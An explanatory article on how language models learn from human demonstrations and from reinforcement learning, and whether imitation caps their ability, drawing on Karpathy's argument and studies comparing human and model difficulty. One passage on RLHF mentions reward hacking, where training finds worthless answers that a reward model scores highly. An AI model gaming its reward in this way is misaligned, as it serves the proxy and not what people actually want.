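# Imitation learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and whether human demonstrations cap what a model can do

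## Three ways a language model learns from people

Imitation learning means training a machine to do a task by having it reproduce examples of others doing it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their training this way. Developers first train them to copy an enormous amount of text that people wrote for other purposes, then a smaller set of questions and answers that people wrote specially for training. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes similar attempts more or less likely depending on how each one scores. Researchers disagree about how much imitation limits the final model. One widely held view is that a system that copies people can at best become as good as those people, and that only certain kinds of reinforcement learning take it any further.

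In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (2025), a lecture for a general audience, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compares training a model to learning from a school textbook. Most of the textbook is exposition, which the student reads, and this corresponds to pretraining. The worked examples, which show a problem with its full solution, correspond to supervised fine-tuning. The practice problems at the end of the chapter correspond to reinforcement learning. The answer key gives their final answers but not the solutions, so the student has to work out how to reach them. People contribute to all three stages, but for the practice problems they supply only the question and a way to mark the answer.

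### Exposition and worked examples

A language model handles text as tokens, chunks that may be a whole word or a piece of one. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, and "hello world" is two of them. Given any text, the model outputs 100,277 probabilities, one for each token that could come next. To make the model write, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers in reinforcement learning use the word "policy" for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

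The probabilities are more or less random at the start. Pretraining brings them into line with real text, typically 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more of web pages, books and code, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) by Nathan Lambert, who has helped build several open models, including Tülu 3. In Karpathy's example of a single step, the training program takes four tokens from a document in which the next token is "post". The model gives "post" a probability of 3%, "direction" 4% and "case" 2%. For each of the model's parameters (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it), the program then works out whether to raise or lower it slightly to make "post" more likely. After the adjustment, the probability of "post" might be 4% and that of "direction" 2%. Pretraining does this for every token in the collection.

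The quantity that these nudges drive down is the imitation loss:

L = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The tokens of a demonstration, an example the model has to reproduce, are y₁, y₂ and so on. The prompt before it is x, which is empty in pretraining, and π is the probability the model gives to the demonstrated token. The sum runs over every token of every demonstration. A token with a probability of 3% adds 3.51 to the loss, one with 4% adds 3.22, and one the model predicts with certainty adds nothing. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the model with the lowest loss is the one most likely to reproduce all the demonstrations word for word. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true or the solution is correct.

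Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. In an example from Lambert, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a base model into one that answers questions. Annotators write prompts and the answers they would like to see, now with much help from language models, and the model is trained further on these examples. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 such examples in 2022, and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024.

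Karpathy calls SFT "algorithmically identical" to pretraining, and *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) likewise gives both stages the same loss. The stages differ in their data and in which tokens count toward the loss. According to a guide from PyTorch, the machine-learning software project, SFT counts only the tokens of the answer, because the model should learn to answer the question and doesn't need to learn the question itself.

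Both stages are therefore behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a policy learns to predict the demonstrator's next step. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that imitation also affects later stages, because reinforcement learning starts from the model that imitation produced and often includes a penalty for straying too far from it. The demonstrator need not be a person. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) classes SFT as off-policy learning, meaning that the model trains on text from outside rather than on its own attempts, and this label also applies when another model wrote the text.

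### Practice problems

In reinforcement learning, the training program runs the model many times on a practice problem with a known answer. In Karpathy's example, Emily buys three apples and two oranges for $13 in total, each orange costs $2, and the model has to find the price of an apple. The answer key lists $3. The program draws each token at random, so the attempts differ. One may set up an equation, another may talk through the problem in English, and another may make an arithmetic mistake. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The program assigns it a reward based only on whether its final answer matches the key, say 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

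Suppose the model makes 15 attempts and 4 of them are right. The average reward is 4/15, or about 0.27. The usual way to learn from such a batch is the policy gradient, which gives each attempt a weight equal to its reward minus the average. Each correct attempt gets +0.73 and each wrong one −0.27. The parameters then move as follows:

change in parameters ∝ Σ A · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The tokens y now come from the model's own attempts. The factor ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make a given token more likely. A is the weight of the attempt containing that token, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the answer to the question "how good was it?" A positive A makes the tokens in that attempt more likely, and a negative A makes them less likely. In the simpler versions of the method, every token in an attempt carries the same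 weight, so a pointless remark in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the decisive step. Useful steps gain more probability than pointless ones only over many attempts, because they appear in correct attempts more often.

Lambert's *Lecture 3*, part of a course on the subject, shows that subtracting a baseline such as the average reward makes the update much less noisy without changing its expected direction. Without this step, the program could still learn from rewards of 1 and 0 by reinforcing the correct attempts and leaving the others alone. GRPO, a variant popular for reasoning tasks, subtracts the average and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, according to the formula in *Language model reinforcement learning at a glance*. In the apple example, this would make the weights roughly +1.66 and −0.60.

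The weights in a batch add up to zero, so if all 15 attempts succeed or all 15 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time. That is a good reason to start with imitation. In Karpathy's account, SFT brings the model close to correct solutions, and the model then learns the rest by trial and error.

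Imitation learning and the policy gradient both train a model by adjusting the log-probabilities of tokens in a text. Imitation uses text from outside the model and raises the log-probability of every token with equal weight. The policy gradient uses text the model wrote, with weights that depend on results and lower the log-probabilities when they are negative. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning, in which an attempt gets a reward of 1 if it reproduces the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, a correct solution that differs from the demonstration by a single word gets the same reward as gibberish.

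### Where the reward comes from

A request for a joke about pelicans has no answer key, unlike the apple problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several of the model's answers to such requests. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in an earlier version of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this reward "at best a proxy objective". It only approximates what people want, so an answer can score well without being what they want.

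Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known result of a mathematics problem or running the tests that a piece of code has to pass. The Tülu 3 project named the method in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous with its R1 model in 2025. As Lambert stresses, RLHF and RLVR use the same policy-gradient algorithms, and only the source of the reward differs. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook for people who run this kind of training, Verma (2026) describes the judge as learned in RLHF and as a program in RLVR.

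### The argument that demonstrations cap a model

Karpathy's case against relying on demonstrations comes down to four premises.

1. People cannot choose good solution traces for a model. A solution trace is the written steps that lead from a problem to its answer. An annotator with several correct traces for the apple problem in front of them can tell which one reads best, but not which one would help the model most, since a step that is trivial for a person may be too large for the model, and the reverse.
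2. An imitator cannot exceed its demonstrators. Karpathy's evidence is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A version that only copied the games of expert players improved for a while and then levelled off below the strongest humans.
3. RLHF inherits the limit, because its reward is itself an imitation of human judgement. Karpathy adds that if the training runs for long enough it finds worthless answers that the reward model scores highly.
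4. Reward from real outcomes removes the limit. Whether a program has won a game of Go, or found the right number, does not depend on what a person would have done in its place, so training can carry on past the human level.

Some of these premises can be true while others are false. If people choose traces badly, demonstrations teach less well, but that doesn't impose a ceiling, and a large enough supply of them might make up for the fault. If an imitator cannot exceed its demonstrators, there is a ceiling even when annotators choose every trace perfectly. The premise about RLHF also requires that people be no better at judging answers than at writing them. Karpathy doubts this, and guesses that RLHF improves models mostly because ranking five poems is much easier than composing one. The premise about real outcomes covers only tasks where somebody can easily check the outcome, which excludes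 the pelican joke and many other tasks.

Karpathy considers demonstrations useful for getting a model started, and the argument concerns only where they stop being enough. It is still widely used. Verma's handbook, for example, opens with what Verma calls "a premise that motivates reward over imitation".

### Three meanings of "cap"

The claim that an imitator cannot exceed its demonstrators is ambiguous, because demonstrators differ. In a hypothetical case, a thousand people of mixed ability each write solutions to the same hundred problems, and a model trains on everything they wrote. The average person solves 60 problems and the best solves 85. For 95 of the problems, at least one person finds the solution, and no human can solve the other five.

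If the cap is the average demonstrator, a model that solves 70 problems has exceeded it. If the cap is the best demonstrator, the model has to solve more than 85. It could do that by combining what different people got right, without producing anything new to humanity. If the cap is whatever any human can do, the model has to solve one of the last five.

Only the lowest of these caps follows almost directly from the imitation loss. The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the demonstrations. If 60% of the people get a problem right, a perfect imitator that samples from those probabilities also gets it right 60% of the time, and over the whole set it scores what the average person scores. Comparing the model with the best demonstrator requires more information, such as how the program picks tokens from the probabilities and whether the people tend to make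 the same mistakes.

Karpathy does not separate these meanings. His remark that a system which merely imitates "can't fundamentally go beyond a human player" sounds like a claim about all humans, but the evidence from Go is only that a program failed to reach the level of Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world at the time. That program may still have been much stronger than the average expert whose games it copied.

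## What is easy for a person may be hard for a model

Karpathy bases his premise that people cannot choose good solution traces for a model on this mismatch in difficulty. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, he illustrates it with four correct solutions to the problem about Emily's fruit. Some set up equations, some explain the reasoning in English, and some give the result almost immediately. An annotator has to pick one of them, or write another, for the model to imitate.

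A written solution has to reach the right answer and show a reader how. Karpathy considers only the first purpose, and asks which solution would make the model most reliable at getting the answer right. He gives two reasons why an annotator can't tell which solution that is, one about computation and one about knowledge.

### How much work fits into one token

A language model computes each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which performs a round of arithmetic on the output of the one before. Karpathy puts a typical large model at about 100 layers. A longer text requires somewhat more computation but doesn't add layers, so the model can carry out only a limited number of operations one after another before it has to output a token. If a calculation needs more than that, the model has to spread it over several tokens by writing down intermediate results,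 which become part of the input for the next token.

Karpathy compares two correct answers to the apple problem. One begins with "The answer is $3" and then explains why. The model has to work out the cost of the oranges, subtract it from the total and divide by three, all in the single pass that produces the "3", because the explanation comes too late to help. The other answer says that the oranges cost $4, then that 13 − 4 = 9, then that 9 / 3 = 3, so no token needs more than one small operation. The first answer is much worse as training data, though a busy reader might well prefer it. The imitation loss rewards the model for predicting "3" at that point whether or not its layers can calculate it. If they can't, the model can lower the loss only by memorising the problem or guessing better.

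In the early 2025 lecture, Karpathy told ChatGPT to answer the problem immediately and write nothing else. It correctly answered $3. He then changed the purchase to 23 apples and 177 oranges, and it answered 5 instead of 7. When he let it write out its working, it got 7.

The shortest of Karpathy's four solutions contains the expression (13 − 4) / 3 =, and he thinks the next token is too hard for a model to produce. His own test suggests otherwise, since ChatGPT had just produced the same 3 without any working. If anything, his mistake supports his case, because the size of step a model can take depends on the model and the numbers, and even someone who builds such systems can't tell by reading a solution whether a step is too big.

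The choice that an annotator faces can be put as an inequality. Suppose a model gets a certain leap right with probability p, and the leap could be broken into n smaller steps, which the model gets right with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Breaking it up makes the solution more reliable when

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ > p

Suppose a model makes a leap correctly 60% of the time. If it can take three smaller steps instead and gets each one right 97% of the time, it gets all three right 91% of the time, so the longer version is clearly better. If the leap already succeeds 99.9% of the time, the extra steps add almost nothing, and each of their tokens requires another pass through the network. Karpathy expects human solutions to contain both leaps that are too large for the model and tokens that it doesn't need.

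Anyone can estimate these probabilities by running the model from the same point a few hundred times and counting how often it succeeds. But an annotator who did this for every line would be doing by hand part of what reinforcement learning does automatically, so the premise holds best for annotators who judge by reading.

Some tasks are hard for a model because of the way text reaches it. Karpathy pasted a row of 177 dots into ChatGPT and asked how many there were, and it answered 161. A person can count the dots easily, but the model receives the row as a handful of tokens, some of which stand for about 20 dots each, and has to turn them into a total in one pass. When Karpathy told it to use code, it copied the row into a short program, which counted the dots correctly. Copying tokens is easy for a model, but an annotator writing for human readers would probably not think to demonstrate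 copying the row into a program instead of counting the dots directly.

### Facts that only one side has

The same mismatch affects knowledge. An annotator may use a fact that the model never learned in pretraining. The step that depends on it is easy to follow for a reader who knows the fact, but it is a sudden jump for the model, and training on such jumps may also teach the model to make facts up. Conversely, pretraining gives a model a lot of advanced mathematics, physics and chemistry that most annotators don't know. For example, an annotator might solve a counting problem by listing every case because they don't know a theorem that solves it in one line. Their demonstration then makes no use of the model's knowledge of the theorem.

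Karpathy supports all this with examples and reasoning about how the networks work, but no measurements. Other researchers have since compared what people and models find difficult, mostly on whole problems, because final answers are easy to mark.

### Thousands of models sit the same test

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how hard each question in six standard test sets is for language models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models in place of students. In the one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, every test-taker has an ability θ and every question has a difficulty β. The probability of a correct answer is

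P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. A program estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. If every model has answered every question, the method puts the questions in the same order as a simple count of wrong answers would. It is more useful when some questions went only to strong models or only to weak ones, because it adjusts for the difference in ability.

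The answers came from a public leaderboard, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each test set. Kordi and colleagues then compared the difficulties with what researchers usually take as signs that a question is hard for people. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when the order is the same, 0 when there is no relation and −1 when the order is reversed.

Most of the correlations between human measures of difficulty and difficulty for models were weak. The highest in the study was 0.56, between answer length and difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems. The number of solution steps had a correlation of 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Neither measure was reliable across datasets. The correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Kordi and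 colleagues conclude that what makes a task difficult for language models differs from what people consider hard.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because many of these "human" measures are only proxies for difficulty. The length of an answer in characters doesn't measure how hard anyone found the question. A school grade shows when pupils usually study a topic, but a question about a topic taught late may be easy for anyone who has just studied it. The measures also don't consistently agree with one another, so some of them must be poor guides to human difficulty. For ARC, a set of school science questions, the comparison did include experts' ratings of each question as easy, medium or hard, and every correlation was positive but weak.

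A similar problem affects a result that looks stronger. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 35 models answer 2,000 advanced mathematics questions that already had difficulty ratings. When they grouped the questions by rating and averaged the models' accuracy in each group, the correlation between rating and accuracy was −0.52, so models tended to do worse on the groups rated harder. But averaging hides the differences between questions in the same group. Across individual questions, the correlation between the rating and how difficult the models found the question was only 0.34. The ratings follow a scale from Art of Problem Solving, an organisation for competition mathematics. Researchers have used language models to assign ratings on this scale, so both correlations may partly reflect a model's estimate of what people find hard.

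### Questions with real students' results

Exam boards have better data because they try out questions on students before using them. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 4,000 questions from four exams, with difficulty labels from such trials. For the United States medical licensing exam, over 300 medical students had answered each question. The researchers gave the questions to 21 models and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for the models as a group.

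| Exam | Correlation between difficulty for students and for models | Of the third that students found hardest: share that over 90% of models solved | Of the third that students found easiest: share that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

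The correlation for the medical exam is low partly because the exam is too easy for the models. For about three quarters of the questions, at least nine in ten models answered correctly, so there is little variation in difficulty to compare with the students' results. Difficulty varies more on the other exams, and there the students' results predict the models' results moderately at best.

The two columns on the right are more informative for Karpathy's argument. Many questions that students get wrong are trivial for models, while hardly any questions that students find easy are too hard for most models. At the level of whole exam questions, the evidence that human solutions contain wasted effort is much stronger than the evidence that they contain leaps too large for a model. The medical exam also illustrates the point about knowledge, since it tests recall of facts that the models have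 mostly learned and many students haven't.

Li, Chen and colleagues also showed each model the questions with their correct answers and asked it to estimate how hard students would find them. The estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with students' actual results. The models were judging people, which is the reverse of the annotator's task, so their poor estimates don't prove that people judge models equally badly.

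Asking a model which questions are hard for it does not solve the problem. In a further test that paired a question a model got wrong with one it got right, the model had rated the former as harder only 56% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. GPT-5 did best, at 67%.

### Human difficulty inside the model

One line of research seems to suggest the opposite. When a model processes a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on some questions and test the probe on others. If it works on the new questions, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

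Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted such probes to 60 models in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*. For problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), whose difficulty ratings come from human contestants' results, the best probe's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.88. For GSM8K, whose ratings come from language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58. They inferred that models represent what people find hard better than what other models find hard. They also trained a small model with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares attempts within a group. As the model's accuracy rose, the probe for human difficulty became more accurate and the probe for model difficulty became less accurate.

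The two ratings belonged to different problems, which made the comparison between them imperfect. GSM8K covers only grade-school arithmetic, and its questions may be harder to rank by difficulty than contest problems of every level. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) removed this flaw by using the same AMC problems for both. Probes still predicted human difficulty better (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). But a formula that used only the words in the question, and nothing from inside the model, reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty, so much of that signal evidently lies in topic and vocabulary.

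These findings are consistent with Karpathy's premise, which concerns what people know about models. A model can contain accurate information about which problems are hard for people even when different problems are hard for the model. The newer study measured how closely the two kinds of difficulty match in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with an adjustable amount of reasoning. The probe's prediction of the model's own difficulties had a correlation with human difficulty of about 0.65 on the lowest reasoning setting and about 0.45 on the highest. The overlap is substantial, and greater than the comparisons with proxies would suggest, but it shrinks as the model reasons longer and solves more problems.

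GPT-OSS-20B also wrote more on the problems that people find hard, even when it solved them reliably. This looks much like the waste that Karpathy expects from training on human solutions, although the study didn't trace it to particular training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues are more cautious than the 2025 paper was, and warn that human difficulty labels "may increasingly mischaracterise what models actually find challenging".

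### People and models agree within one kind of task

Some of these results show fair agreement and others almost none. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, found a pattern that explains some of the difference. They gave 100 puzzles of five types to people recruited online and to three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They measured difficulty by effort, meaning the time people took to reach a correct answer and the number of reasoning tokens a model used before reaching a valid one.

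Wang and colleagues found that, within a single type of puzzle, the puzzles that took people more effort generally took models more effort too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Correlations between the models themselves were no higher. But when all five types were pooled, the correlations between people and models were negative, ranging from −0.51 to −0.32. The reversal came mainly from two types. Combining four numbers to make 24 took people the most effort and every model the least. Finding the shortest path through a maze took the models the most effort but was easier than average for people.

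*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) also reports that models spend more tokens on the items that take people longer, in this case when choosing the most likely explanation for something. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) finds the same for hard decisions in content movderation, but adds that such a correlation doesn't show that people and models reach their decisions in the same way. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), small reasoning models given deliberately confusing program code tended to fail on the items that people failed on, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, while models without reasoning training showed almost no relation. When different tasks are compared, the one that is harder for people can be easier for models. According to *Artificial Effort* (2026), behavioural economists have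 long treated addition as a demanding task for people in experiments and counting zeros in a table as a lighter one. All 23 models in that study did the additions perfectly, but counting zeros was one of their weak points.

Even within one kind of task, the items that are hard for people are not always the ones that are hard for models. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), Hardy combined 890 results from studies in which language models graded children's short answers. How hard human experts found the grading had no detectable effect on how well the models did, and some of the questions that people graded most easily were the hardest for models. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested invented words and found no general match between the number of reasoning tokens models used and the time people took to respond. Misspelt and invented words both split into unusual tokens, much as the row of dots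 did, which may explain these exceptions, although neither study establishes the cause.

Annotators can therefore rely only partly on their own experience to judge what is hard for a model. If they find one piece of arithmetic harder than another, it is probably harder for the model too. But a solution trace often mixes arithmetic with recalling a theorem, reading a diagram or keeping track of cases, and their experience is little help in predicting which of these will be hardest for the model.

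### From whole problems to single steps

Karpathy's argument is about the steps within a solution, and a score for the whole problem doesn't show which steps are hard. Suppose one problem needs 20 steps, each of which a model gets right 98% of the time, and another needs two steps, each of which it gets right 82% of the time. If any mistake spoils the answer, the model solves both problems about 67% of the time, so they are equally difficult under item response theory. But only the two-step problem has steps hard enough that an annotator should break them into smaller ones. Even if people and models ranked every problem in the same order of difficulty, they could still need solutions written differently.

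Kordi and colleagues counted the steps in reference solutions and found that problems with more steps were harder for models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, but not on MATH, a set of competition problems. The GSM8K result is what one would expect if each step carried a similar risk of error. Steps in the MATH solutions may vary too much for that, since one line may leave out a page of algebra and the next may only simplify a fraction. Those steps may be uneven for human readers too, so the result shows that counting them is a poor way to measure difficulty for models, but not that it works any better for people.

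In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues trained a model to rewrite mathematics problems so that other models would fail them more often, then picked out the rewrites that changed only the surface. One rewrite of a problem about a table tennis tournament introduces the letters R and L for the numbers of right-handed and left-handed players. The reasoning needed is the same, but Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, solved the original and failed the new version. Over all such rewrites, accuracy fell from 80% to 69% on easy problems and from 63% to 44% on hard ones. *RIDE* assumes that these changes make no difference to people, but nobody tested that, and it is doubtful for some of them, such as those that add irrelevant information or change the numbers. Still, if a change of notation can decide whether a model succeeds, an annotator has little basis for choosing between two phrasings of the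 same step.

People and models also choose different solutions when several are correct. Wang and colleagues gave them puzzles that each had three to eight valid answers. They scored the variety of each group's choices from 0, if it always gave the same answer, to 1, if it gave every valid answer equally often. People averaged 0.82 and the models between 0.29 and 0.48. On the Sudoku puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.02 because it almost always chose the same answer. Part of the gap is to be expected, since hundreds of different people will vary more than one model asked a hundred times. But the models' favourite answers were also far more similar to one another's than to people's. The study recorded only final answers, so we can't tell from it whether the methods used to reach them differed in the same way.

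### Whether the mismatch shrinks as models improve

Strong models now rarely fail on many problems that people consider hard. *PerfArena* (2026) tested recent models on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, which labels each one easy, medium or hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of the easy problems and 99% of the hard ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 100% and 97%. The labels still track difficulty for weaker models, with GPT-5.4 mini dropping from 99% on easy problems to 73% on hard ones. Topic may help predict where strong models fail. Every model had its lowest success rate on number theory, tied with another topic for one model, and even GPT-6 Astra solved only 90% of those problems. This is weak evidence, because each topic had only three to five problems.

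Better performance has not made models' rankings of difficulty more like people's. The correlation for GPT-OSS-20B fell when the model reasoned longer, and the reversal between arithmetic and mazes appeared in models from 2026. GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4.1 at estimating what students find hard, with a correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.44. The main evidence against this pattern comes from the small models that read confusing code, among which those trained to reason were closer to people than the rest.

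Human demonstrations are likely to cause different problems for weak and strong models. For a weak model, the danger is that one step requires too much computation at once. A strong model can handle most human steps easily, so a demonstration is more likely to slow it down or steer it away from a better method it already has.

Dutch word puzzles show how hard it can be for people to tell what a model is good at. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgements were wrong. The researchers went through these puzzles by hand and could not find a single cause for the model's success.

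## What happens when models are trained on human-written solutions

If people and models find different steps hard, a model should learn less from human-written solutions than from solutions that suit it. Several groups have tested this by training copies of the same model on different solutions to the same problems. The copies trained on human solutions usually performed worse, sometimes even when the other solutions reached the wrong answer.

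### Fifty problems and four versions

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test, run by a team led from the chipmaker Nvidia. The team took 50 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics, such as finding all whole-number solutions of x² + 2y² = z². Volunteers who used to compete in mathematics, now students, professors and engineers, wrote full solutions. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, on these 50 solutions, then tested it on 256 competition problems from 2024 and 2025, with 64 attempts at each.

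The average share of correct attempts, known as pass@1, was 5.5%. When the researchers repeated the training with 50 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model from the same family that reasons at length before it answers, pass@1 was 19.3%. For comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model more than twice the size that does not reason in that way, scored 11.7%.

The 5.5% came from the first version of the human solutions. The volunteers had to record their thinking in great detail and avoid copying the style of reasoning models. The team then revised the solutions three times, each time with a new idea of what the model was missing.

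- The second version divided each solution into phases with headings such as "Let's consider a straightforward approach" and "But wait...", which marked a mistake or an obstacle.
- The third added a section that tries out special cases, a technique that teachers use with human students.
- The fourth changed the order of the steps. People usually write a solution after they have found it, so they often state a conclusion before the steps that support it. A model may find that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are equal, and only then that the triangle is equilateral. The team reordered the human solutions to follow a path that someone might take to discover the answer.

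| Training text | Examples | pass@1 | Problems where the most common of 64 answers was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 | 50 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 | 50 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4 after a model edited it (two different prompts) | 50 | 7.8% and 10.0% | 18.0% and 15.6% |
| Model without long reasoning (two different prompts) | 2,499 and 4,953 | 12.3% and 11.5% | 14.8% and 14.5% |
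| Reasoning model | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

None of the revisions helped. The differences between the versions are small enough to be noise, but this is still the closest thing to a direct test of Karpathy's first premise. Experts who knew their solutions had failed, and who were trying to write for a model, could not work out what to change. The human solutions seem to have taught the model very little. With no training and just 20 of the reasoning model's traces in its prompt, Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.4%, about the same as after training on the first human version.

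The phrases that the second version borrowed can't be the main reason the reasoning model's traces work. Du and colleagues deleted the ten most frequent ones, such as "but wait", from the traces and still got 18.7%. Correct answers weren't essential either, since training on fifty traces in which the reasoning model had reached a wrong answer produced a score of 21.2%.

Du and colleagues suspect that the human solutions varied too much in style, since several people wrote them and 50 examples are too few for the model to find a common pattern. Scores rose when Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the instruction-following version of the model, added checks and reflections to the human text, which gives this explanation some support. But the edit that worked best also cut the average length from 3,171 tokens to 1,367, so it changed more than the style. A uniform style can't be enough on its own, because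 training on thousands of solutions written entirely by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct produced scores of only about 12%.

Those solutions didn't record a real search for the answer. The reasoning model wrote its traces while still looking for a solution, and they included wrong turns and checks. The volunteers could describe a search, but in the fourth version they were reconstructing it after solving the problem. Nobody in the study recorded people thinking aloud as they worked, so we don't know whether training on such recordings would have worked better.

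### Measuring how foreign a text is

The imitation loss can also serve as a measuring instrument. Before any training, a program runs the model over a text and averages the loss per token. A high average means that the model would be unlikely to write the text itself. Researchers often convert this average into perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

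Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, used both measures to compare human and synthetic solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The human solutions came with the dataset. To get synthetic ones, the researchers had Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT attempt each problem 64 times, and kept one attempt with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer where they could. They then fine-tuned smaller models on one kind of solution at a time. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 per token on the human solutions and 0.57 on the correct synthetic ones. These losses correspond to a typical probability of 42% for each human token and 57% for each synthetic token.

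The models also learned more from the synthetic solutions, which were more familiar to them. On 500 test problems, Gemma-2-2B solved 17% after training on human solutions and 23% after training on the correct synthetic ones. Llama-3.1-8B solved 19% with human solutions and up to 23% with synthetic ones. Both models did as well without training on the human solutions when the prompt included four worked examples, so that training again added little.

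Traces with wrong final answers also beat the human solutions, though by less on MATH, where they brought Gemma-2-2B to 19%. On GSM8K, 594 such traces brought the model to 40%, compared with 29% for human solutions and 38% for correct synthetic ones. A trace with a wrong answer can still contain correct steps. When Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma-2-27B-IT's wrong-answer traces, they found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces with right answers, four contained faulty reasoning. In one of these, the model counted some combinations of school courses twice, missed others, and reached the correct total of 9 by luck.

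Correctness does matter when the traces are equally familiar. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, Gemma-2-2B solved 36% after training on correct traces and 16% after training on wrong ones. The researchers also asked Gemma-2-27B-IT for deliberately absurd solutions to the MATH problems. A similar example, about lemonade, multiplies the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of the number of lemons. The absurd traces had a starting loss of 0.59, almost as low as that of the good ones, but training on them alone cut the score to 8%. The loss measures how much a text sounds like the model, so even nonsense can have a low loss.

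To separate the effect of wording from that of the mathematics, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions without adding any details. This raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20%. Gemma-2-9B went from 30% to 37%, which was better than the 34% it reached with correct synthetic traces. The result is good evidence that wording matters, but it has weaknesses. Perplexity fell only from 4.00 to 3.87, a small change to explain such gains. In the paper's printed example, the paraphrase also ends with a stock "Final Answer" line required by the prompt, which the human solution lacks, so some of the improvement may come from learning the expected format. For the smaller model, the gain is only 15 more problems out of 500.

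One model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, didn't fit the pattern. It solved 53% of the MATH problems before training, 56% after training on human solutions, and only 52% after training on correct solutions from Gemma-2-27B-IT. Chandra and colleagues think the model had little left to learn from such problems. On a set of short programming tasks, the same model scored 28% with human solutions, 46% with paraphrased human solutions and 47% with synthetic ones.

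### Whether the advantage comes from a stronger author

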